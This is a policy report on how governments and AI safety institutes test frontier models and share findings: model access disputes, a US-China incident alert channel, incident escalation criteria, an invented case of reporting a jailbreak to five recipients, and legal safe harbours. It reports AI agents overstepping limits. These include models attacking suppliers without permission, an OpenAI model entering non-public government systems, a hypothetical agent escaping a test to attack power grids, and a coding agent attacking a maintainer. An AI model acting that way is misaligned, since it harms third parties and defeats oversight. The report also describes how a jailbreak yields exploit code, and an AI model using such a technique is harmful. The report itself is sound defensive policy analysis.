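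In April 2026 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

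Access became less reliable in September:

- On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch.
- Around the same time, the institute did test OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, as a government spokesperson pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
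- Later in the month ENISA began testing Mythos 5 for the EU after months of talks. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.
- On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. As Kelly reported, these were the models that the White House wanted American authorities to test before the British institute did.
- The administration had dropped that request by 11 October, which The Straits Times described as a softer American stance on international safety work.

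The practical effect depended on how a model was released. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, though it has to wait until launch. On 28 September, while the request still stood, the institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model attacked its targets' software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, so its launch did not give the institute access.

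### A company decision or growing protectionism

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1, so outsiders have had to guess.

This may have been a one-off decision about one model. Anthropic had given the institute Mythos Preview five months earlier and was giving ENISA access to Mythos 5 that same month. OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and stressed that it was still working with the company.

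British officials privately feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, according to the Financial Times. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the report "just the start of what is to come". In McBride's view, Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, had already reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

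TNW suggested that the Mythos 5.1 decision would look like an exception if Anthropic's next leading model reached the institute before release. Three weeks later the White House asked both companies to hold their models back. That makes it hard to treat the events of September as one company's choice, though it doesn't prove that the government was also behind the Mythos 5.1 decision. The White House defended itself by saying that it had treated earlier frontier models the same way. This is true of GPT-6 Astra only if American testers had finished with it before the British began, which neither government has confirmed.

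The October reversal is evidence against a settled policy of shutting allies out. It also shows how little the institute controls, since a request from one White House office stopped its early tests of two companies' models.

Commentators disagreed about the remedy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the developer also loses something by skipping the British tests. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. But a British law would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1 if the developer chose not to supply it in Britain.

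### Institutes in countries without leading developers

Developers want to work with the UK's institute, which has £66 million a year and can pay higher salaries than the rest of the civil service. Most of the Network's members have neither a leading developer at home nor a testing team as large as the UK's.

Germany is still building its institute, which its National Security Council approved on 8 June 2026, more than two years after Germany signed the Seoul statement. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, conclude that until the institute is fully working, Germany depends substantially on "what partner institutions abroad are willing to share". They also see a problem with starting it inside the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. Both agencies have enforcement powers, and a developer may refuse to show an unreleased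 model to people who work alongside its regulator.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might give those agencies only general findings about AI risks, without identifying any developer. This would protect the institute's access to models, but the German officials with the power to act on a dangerous model might be the last to learn which one it was. The UK avoids this problem by giving its institute no regulatory powers.

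In April, Kendall said the UK would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Pooling staff and methods would save small institutes a lot of work, but it would not give any of them access to a closed model. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out all foreign users.

Open-weight models are the exception, because an institute needs only computing power to test them. In July 2026, the British institute compared the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on cybersecurity tasks. The Chinese models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. An institute in Nairobi or Berlin can therefore test an open-weight model to learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year before.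 This helps it plan defences but comes too late to warn it about a new release.

### China and the Network

China signed the declaration at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, but it did not sign the Seoul statement and is not a member of the Network. Its rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together several existing Chinese research bodies. The Network seems unlikely to invite China as long as CAISI describes its own work there as countering authoritarian influence.

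Network members test Chinese models anyway, because the best-known ones have open weights. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3, so its developer, Moonshot, could read the conclusions. If the institutes also had working jailbreaks too dangerous to publish, they would have had to contact Moonshot directly, because the Network has no public procedure for sending findings to a non-member.

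A Chinese laboratory that finds a flaw in an American model can't report it through the Network either, and China's vulnerability rules may bar it from telling anyone abroad except the model's developer. If the flaw is a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Kimi, the institutes in London and Washington may therefore learn of it only if Anthropic decides to pass it on.

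## Warning other governments in an emergency

Safety institutes take weeks or months to compare test results, but some failures would cause damage much sooner. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent starts breaking into a Chinese electricity company from servers in the United States. This would look like an American cyberattack to officials in Beijing. The US government would want to tell them within minutes that it wasn't one, and explain how to stop the agent.

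A milder incident has already occurred between allies. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

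### The US-China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the arrangement did not continue after the change of US administration. It counts only one concrete understanding from that period, a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

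On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). The proposal left out export controls on chips, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation.

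Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed both the next day, in slightly different words, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

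| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September talks | The US proposed an alert mechanism | The two sides discussed issues "relating to AI" |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese text does not use the term. Most researchers use it for AI that far exceeds human ability. An official who read "SI incidents" that way might conclude that almost nothing qualified.

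In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement mentions neither topic.

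BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Washington had tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

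None of this put the alert channel into service. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or that the November round of the dialogue had taken place.

### What the governments have not disclosed

The public statements leave out most of what an official would need to use the channel:

- Triggers. No text defines a reportable incident. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The second version wouldn't cover an American discovery of a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model.
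- Operators. Nobody has said which ministry or agency will staff the channel, or whether someone will be on duty at night. Bessent runs the Treasury, which doesn't normally respond to cyberattacks.
- Response times. Bessent said "promptly", with no number of minutes or hours.
- What happens next. The recipient has no stated duty to acknowledge an alert, investigate it or report back.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A Chinese scholar quoted in the aisafetychina newsletter gives the same warning about malfunctioning AI systems. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrower work, including a channel for incidents and exercises for hypothetical emergencies.

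The two armed forces separately agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If a military AI system acts in an unintended way before the memorandum is concluded, it is unclear whether officials should use the AI channel.

### Deciding which incidents to escalate

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose criteria that could fill the first of these gaps. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws and from emergency rules in fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight checks. An official would go through them in order:

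1. Causation: did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude this type of incident, as many do for military systems?
3. Immediate threats: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough to escalate, even if nobody has been harmed yet.
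4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them as a group.
5. Severity: what kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require help from other countries?
7. Irreversible harm: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

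The process ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination because it poses an immediate threat or involves severe harm that spreads across borders. "Alert" means other countries should get information or support, for example after a near miss. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

Gomez and colleagues left out intent because investigators rarely know it at the start and a dangerous event needs a response either way. That is a good rule for deciding whether to send a warning, but the warning itself should address intent, because a rival government will probably want to know about that before anything else.

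### Ten past incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the checks to ten documented incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate threat |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent, up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severity as a group |
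| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severity as a group |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible harm |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible harm |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
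| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | None stated |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

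The checks worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI's part was clear, such as the hacking campaign. They were much less reliable for harm that builds up from many small cases. The results count both the Grok images and the ChatGPT users as escalations, although according to the paper neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way of adding these together, so an official applying it strictly might not have escalated either case.

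The discarded cases are more worrying for an emergency channel. If investigators find a poison and a suspect's chat history, they may need days to determine whether a model gave useful help, and other countries may want to know before then. The scope check would also remove military AI, where a misunderstanding between the United States and China could be most dangerous.

The "alert" for the coding agent is also debatable, since losing control of an agent is supposed to count as an immediate threat. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it was hard to establish who, if anyone, had lost control.

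Gomez and colleagues also varied details of the incidents, such as the number of countries affected or how much data the developer supplied, to see when the outcome would change. They report no separate results for these variants, so it isn't clear how easily a small change in the facts turns an "alert" into an "escalate". The same people designed the checks, picked the incidents and judged the outcomes. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and suggest exercises with a wider group.

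Some of the incidents aren't emergencies in the ordinary sense because the harm has no clear beginning or end. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed the mental-health risk signs. If harm like this triggered an alert, the alert would never end. The paper proposes monitoring the normal rate and escalating only when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. No AI company publishes the continuous data this would need.

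For the US-China channel, the three immediate threats would make a reasonable first list of triggers, but the governments would accept some more readily than others. The US is unlikely to tell China about stolen weights if it suspects that China stole them. Reporting that a model helped with a biological weapon would reveal a weakness in the model's safeguards. Loss of control is the best place to start, because the government giving the warning has a strong interest in convincing the other that it did not order the agent's actions.

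A government can warn others only about what it knows, and in most kinds of AI incident the developer sees the danger first. California's reporting law did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a developer could stay silent about a similar event without breaking any state rule, even if the event could start a diplomatic crisis.

### What a first warning can contain

The first message only has to help the recipient act safely for the next few hours. In the example of the runaway agent, it could be as short as this:

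| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What is happening | An AI agent from an American company has escaped from a test and is breaking into power companies' servers |
| Which systems are affected | A named remote-access program, versions 4 to 6 |
| What to do | Disconnect those servers from the internet, change administrators' passwords and keep the logs |
| Intent and status | The US government did not order this; the company has shut down the copies it controls, but others may be running |
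| Certainty and timing | Confirmed at 14:20 UTC; next update by 16:20 |

The warning leaves out the prompts, the flaw the agent is exploiting, how it escaped, and any names or account details. It therefore raises no privacy problem and shouldn't need an American export licence. China's rules may become stricter about technical detail. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the export-control catalogue, though they say normal international exchanges could continue. A Chinese warning this short would probably contain none of those technologies.

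Secrecy and confidentiality duties can still apply to a message this short. Officials could get permission much faster if the agencies concerned had already approved a standard wording, with blanks for the affected product and the time. Developers could agree in their testing contracts that a government may pass on these facts in an emergency.

Naming the affected program is the riskiest part of a warning, because a skilled hacker who knows where to look may find the flaw. If no fix exists, the sender could name the program but recommend only general precautions, such as disconnecting it. Leaving the name out would keep the flaw secret but make the warning nearly useless to a power company.

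More detail can follow once lawyers have cleared it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two countries might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A second message could therefore include signs of the intrusion that defenders can search for in their logs, while the developer and the software's maker keep the method confidential.

### Whether a rival would believe the warning or answer the call

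False alarms are likely, because AI agents misbehave often. The UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in one set of tests in July. If every such event triggered an alert, the people on duty would soon stop treating alerts as urgent. It helps to set a high threshold for alerts and to have senders state clearly how sure they are.

Bluffing is a harder problem. A government that had hacked a power company could blame an AI agent and offer help. The recipient can check parts of the warning against its own logs, such as whether the attack stopped when the sender claimed to have shut the agent down. But a match wouldn't prove that an agent was responsible, since a human hacker could stop at the same moment.

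The channel could also help each side spy on the other. A quick warning shows how well the sender can monitor foreign networks, and a recipient that asks detailed questions about one program suggests that it uses that program. The recipient should therefore be able to acknowledge an alert without explaining anything.

China has also left American calls unanswered in past crises. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an attack Washington called accidental. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an alert mechanism was easily achievable but questioned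 whether the two countries would use it effectively. The reporters also noted that the proposal has no role for private companies, which run the models.

Supporters reply that the two sides don't need to trust each other first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour, so they can find a fault or an absent operator before an emergency.

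Regular contact between junior officials would fix some but not all of these problems. People who exchange test messages and reports of minor incidents every week learn what a normal alert looks like, which makes false alarms and bluffs easier to recognise. If they are permanent staff, their contact is also more likely to survive a change of president than the Geneva talks were. Such contact wouldn't have changed much in 2023, when the Pentagon got through and China refused to talk. A duty officer can accept a written warning even while a minister is refusing calls, so the channel should deliver short messages that need no conversation.

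## A worked example: one jailbreak report sent to five recipients

This case is invented, including its dates, numbers and outcomes, but the laws and named sources are real. On Monday 12 October 2026 (day 0), researchers at a British university confirm that one jailbreak works in 18 of 20 attempts on each of two models. An American company runs the first model on its own servers, and the second is a Chinese open-weight model.

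The team holds 400 transcripts. It made 363 of them with test accounts and invented requests, and has checked that the models' answers don't mention real people. The other 37 contain real users' names and email addresses. They come from a British web-hosting company that resells access to the American model. The company noticed some customers making odd requests, so someone outside the team already knows the technique.

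In one test, the American model also wrote working exploit code for a previously unknown flaw in a Dutch company's file-transfer program. The team rates the jailbreak CJS-3 (high). The team has not signed a confidentiality agreement, and neither developer is on a sanctions list or the US Entity List.

### What each recipient gets

| Recipient | What it gets | What the team leaves out | Check that decides it | Channel | Day |
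|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Conclusion, rating, method, cleaned prompts and 20 transcripts from its own model | User transcripts and exploit code | Privacy law | Its jailbreak-reporting programme | 1 |
| Chinese developer | The same, for its own model | User transcripts, exploit code and results for the American model | UK export controls | Its security address, encrypted | 3 |
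| South Korean institute | Conclusion, rating, method and cleaned prompts for the Chinese model | All transcripts and exploit code | UK export controls | Encrypted message to a named official | 4 |
| EU AI Office | Conclusion, rating, model versions, dates and the developers' responses | Method, prompts, all transcripts and exploit code | Terms of the American reporting programme | Letter to a named official | 5 |
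| Public | Conclusion, general description and fixed versions | Prompts, all transcripts and exploit code | The same programme's terms on publication | Notice on the team's website | 45 |

The team sends the exploit code to the Dutch company on day 0, because only that company can repair the program. None of the five recipients gets the code.

The 37 user transcripts don't leave Britain either. The American developer may want them to trace the accounts involved, but its own servers handled those conversations. The hosting company can tell the developer where to find them under their existing contract. The five versions use only 40 of the 400 transcripts, 20 for each model.

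The team reads the American developer's reporting terms before submitting anything. In this example, they resemble the terms of Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that programme lets anyone report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons forbid outside disclosure without consent. Under terms like those, the team might have needed the American developer's permission to send the other four versions.

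The export check is simple for versions of the report that leave out the exploit. The UK's exemption for vulnerability disclosure should cover the version sent to the Chinese developer, because the developer will repair its own model. The team can't rely on that exemption for the South Korean institute, which won't be making repairs. The team therefore removes any explanation of how to build an exploit from the institute's version, since that might be controlled technology, but keeps the prompts so the institute can test them on its own copy of the Chinese model.

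The Chinese developer gets its version two days after the American developer because it may have to pass the report to a Chinese ministry, and the same prompts work on the American model. The delay gives the American company time to block them, but it also leaves users of the Chinese model exposed for two more days, so another team could reasonably decide to tell both developers at once. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that the center notified OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on the same day.

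The AI Office is the hardest recipient to reach. The European Commission has a complaints channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, but it only takes complaints about broken rules, and the team isn't alleging that anyone broke one. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to tell outsiders about any direct channels that exist for reporting to them or to the AI Office (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The American developer has signed, so the team asks it for a contact.

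Each version carries the same reference number, so if the American developer later files its own report about the jailbreak, the AI Office can see that both documents concern the same problem.

### Which deadlines start on day 9

On Wednesday 21 October (day 9), criminals use a reworded version of the technique on the American company's website chatbot. The chatbot writes them an exploit for the file-transfer flaw, which the Dutch company hasn't yet fixed. They steal patient records from a hospital in Hanover, but the hospital keeps running and nobody is hurt. Investigators recover the criminals' chat history and tell both companies the same afternoon.

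| Who | Rule | Does it start on day 9? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch software company | Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, because criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product | Day 10 |
| German hospital | GDPR breach notification | Yes, whether or not AI was involved | Day 12 |
| American developer | EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Day 14 |
| American developer | Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not, because the criminals used a chatbot on a website | None |
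| American developer | AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system | None |
| American developer | California's SB 53 | No | None |
| American developer | New York's RAISE Act | No, because it takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| Chinese developer | EU Code of Practice | No, because its model was not involved | None |
| Chinese developer | China's vulnerability rules | No, because any deadline started on day 3 | Day 5 |
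| South Korean institute and British team | None that applies | No | None |

Before day 9 the jailbreak was at most a near miss under the Code, so the American developer had no duty to report it. The developer now has five days to report it, including a weekend. It doesn't need to know the root cause by day 14, but it must record what is missing, as act legal explains. The team's report from day 1 already contains much of the information required for the final report.

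California's deadline doesn't start, and it might not have started even if the loss had been much larger. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here criminals directed the model. The 24-hour duty applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so even an attack that put the hospital's patients in immediate danger might not have triggered it.

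In China, the team's message may start the provider's two-day deadline for telling the industry ministry. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises the provider's duties as beginning when it discovers a vulnerability or is told of one.

The developer could argue that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, but the ministry might disagree, so the team assumes that officials will have its report by day 5. DeepSeek made a similar argument in its reply to the CERT Coordination Center, calling the reported problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural-level vulnerability, but it was not addressing the Chinese rules.

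No law gives the British team a deadline, but it tells all four organisations about the attack the same day. It also raises its rating to CJS-4, because criminals now have the technique. On day 10 the team publishes a short warning, agreed with both companies, that advises users of the file-transfer program to take it offline until a fix arrives. The rest of the public notice stays on its original schedule. Anthropic's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software similarly allows it to publish details sooner if that would help defenders against attacks in progress.

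### How to tell whether the sharing worked

A recipient can open a report and still be unable to do anything with it. The team therefore asks each developer for four pieces of information. These are the American developer's results:

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A named person confirms that the files open | 5 hours |
| Reproduction | The recipient's own success rate, with the number of attempts and the model version | 16 of 20, on day 2 |
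| Repair | The time from receipt until the model passes an agreed test | 11 days |
| Reply | The recipient tells the team what it found and changed | Day 13 |

The developer blocked the exact prompts on day 3, two days after receiving them. But the team's reworded versions still worked in 9 of 20 attempts, and the criminals had also reworded their prompts. A broader fix on day 12 stopped all 100 attempts in a test that included new wordings. If the developer had tested only the original prompts, it could have reported a two-day fix and missed the weakness the criminals used.

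The law firm Burges Salmon reports a real case in which the US institute, CAISI, found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. But CAISI was already working with the company, and the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which are usually easier to fix than a jailbreak.

The CERT Coordination Center's notice is a better guide to what an outside team can expect. The center contacted most of the developers on 6 March 2025 and published the notice on 25 April, 50 days later. DeepSeek replied after three weeks. The other six companies listed had provided no statement. The notice reports that various developers had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but readers can't tell which ones or when. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish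 the time to fix for each model, which would be useful if every developer had to pass the same kind of test.

Repairing the Chinese model achieves less, because copies of the old version remain in use after its developer releases a safer one on day 26. The team therefore also asks the South Korean institute how many organisations running the old version it has warned.

China's vulnerability rules may also prevent the developer from saying much in reply. The team asks only whether the jailbreak worked and which version fixes it, so the developer doesn't have to disclose any related flaws it found.

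The useful measure for the AI Office is whether it confirms receipt and, after day 9, asks the American developer about the earlier warning, since it isn't expected to reproduce or repair anything.

### When redaction breaks the finding

The most reliable prompt came from one of the 37 user transcripts and contained an engineer's name, an email address and the names of internal projects. The team first ran it through an automatic redaction tool, which blacked out all of these and several harmless details. The redacted prompt succeeded on the American model in 3 of 20 attempts, down from 18 of 20 for the original.

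| | Original prompt | Redacted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 90% | 15% |
| Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) | 70% to 97% | 5% to 36% |
| Chance that three attempts all fail | 0.1% | 61% |
| Attempts needed for at least a 95% chance of one success | 2 | 19 |
| Chance that ten attempts all fail after a repair that did nothing | Almost zero | 20% |

The last three rows assume the measured rates are the true ones. The two plausible ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the true rate were 5%, the bottom of its range, an analyst would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once.

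Redaction also makes it harder to test the repair. If the developer installed a filter that did nothing and then ran the redacted prompt ten times, the developer would have a one-in-five chance of seeing every attempt fail and wrongly concluding that the filter worked. The developer might also underrate the jailbreak, because a technique that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponisation.

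The team goes back to the original prompt and replaces the real names and addresses with invented ones of the same kind. This version works in 17 of 20 attempts, too close to 18 to show a real difference, and the team sends it to the recipients. If the law had allowed only the blacked-out prompt, the team should still have sent it, along with its 3-in-20 success rate and advice to try it at least 19 times.

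### Common mistakes

Sending everyone the same version would take less work, but it wouldn't suit all five recipients. To be safe for the public, it would have to leave out the prompts, and then neither developer could reproduce the jailbreak. Including them would give the AI Office working prompts it doesn't need. Even Longpre and colleagues, who designed a single form for many recipients, accept that some will need information that no one form can reasonably collect.

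Teams also start legal review too late. In this example, the university's lawyers cleared all five versions on day 0, along with a warning template for use in an attack, so on day 9 the British team only had to fill in the facts. If the team had first asked a lawyer about the 37 user transcripts that day, the Dutch company's 24 hours might have run out before the answer came.

The other common mistake is to have no named contact abroad. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked one, so a team reporting to a major developer will usually find an address. It may be the wrong address, because many companies want AI flaws sent to a separate channel. The study also found that they seldom accept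 reports of jailbreaks.

Having an address also doesn't guarantee that a person will read the message. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, and got only an automatic reply. A British team could ask its government's institute for an introduction. The institute's staff should know whom to call at the American developers whose models they test, and at their South Korean counterpart. For the Chinese developer, the team would probably have to find a contact itself, and it should do so before it has anything urgent to report.

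## Proposed legal mechanisms and what each would fix

Most of the laws that slow the sharing of AI findings serve other purposes, and governments could change some of them without giving those up. The proposals range from protecting individual testers to a treaty between states. A technical alternative is to leave the data or the model where it is and let outsiders run tests on it.

### Safe harbours for testers and sharers

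A safe harbour written into law would bind prosecutors and courts as well as companies, unlike the promises in bug-bounty schemes. Belgium passed one for good-faith security researchers in 2023 and Portugal in 2025, both with conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly. For AI, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers in 2024 to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the think tank RUSI, suggests putting a similar promise into testing contracts. In return, the tester would have to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours.

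These promises protect people who test. The main precedent for protecting people who share is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before it passed, company lawyers in almost every sector advised against exchanging threat information, according to Lawfare, because they feared lawsuits and antitrust claims. The fear discouraged sharing even where the real risk was small. The Act responded in several ways:

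- Companies may share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government, even if another federal, state or local law would forbid it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.
- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules, under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Protection from liability* (2024).
- Sharing under the Act does not break antitrust law.
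- Regulators face limits on using what a company tells the federal government against it, and the public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests.
- Companies must remove personal information first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent official reviews found no breaches of this rule.

The Act would need changes to work well for AI findings. It doesn't specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, so hidden text that makes an agent leak files probably qualifies. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison may not qualify, because nobody is attacking a computer system.

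The Act's definitions of who may share exclude foreign governments, so an American company that warns the UK's AI Security Institute directly probably gets no protection for that message. The Act also leaves secrecy rules and private contracts in force, so it doesn't release a tester from a non-disclosure agreement.

The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. It now expires on 11 December 2026, as Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

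Critics can argue that the Act has achieved little. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the Act as underused and attributes this to continuing fear of liability, the narrow range of information covered, too many low-value reports, and how little the government gives companies in return.

Supporters reply that these are reasons to improve the Act. Michael Daniel, who runs a threat-sharing alliance of security companies, wants Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. This also supports the critics, because it suggests that established groups no longer depend much on the Act. An AI version would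 probably be most useful for companies that have never shared before.

### Confidentiality arrangements between regulators

Article 78 of the AI Act already lets the EU exchange confidential AI files with foreign regulators once an arrangement is in place, so officials mainly need to negotiate one rather than pass a new law. The EU's 2017 commitment with the US Food and Drug Administration is a possible model for a bilateral arrangement.

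Since 2002, more than 120 securities regulators have signed a single memorandum on exchanging investigation files and keeping them confidential. Each applicant must first show that its national law lets it do both. A similar memorandum for AI would spare the AI Office from negotiating separately with every country, and the entry test would show which countries need to change their laws.

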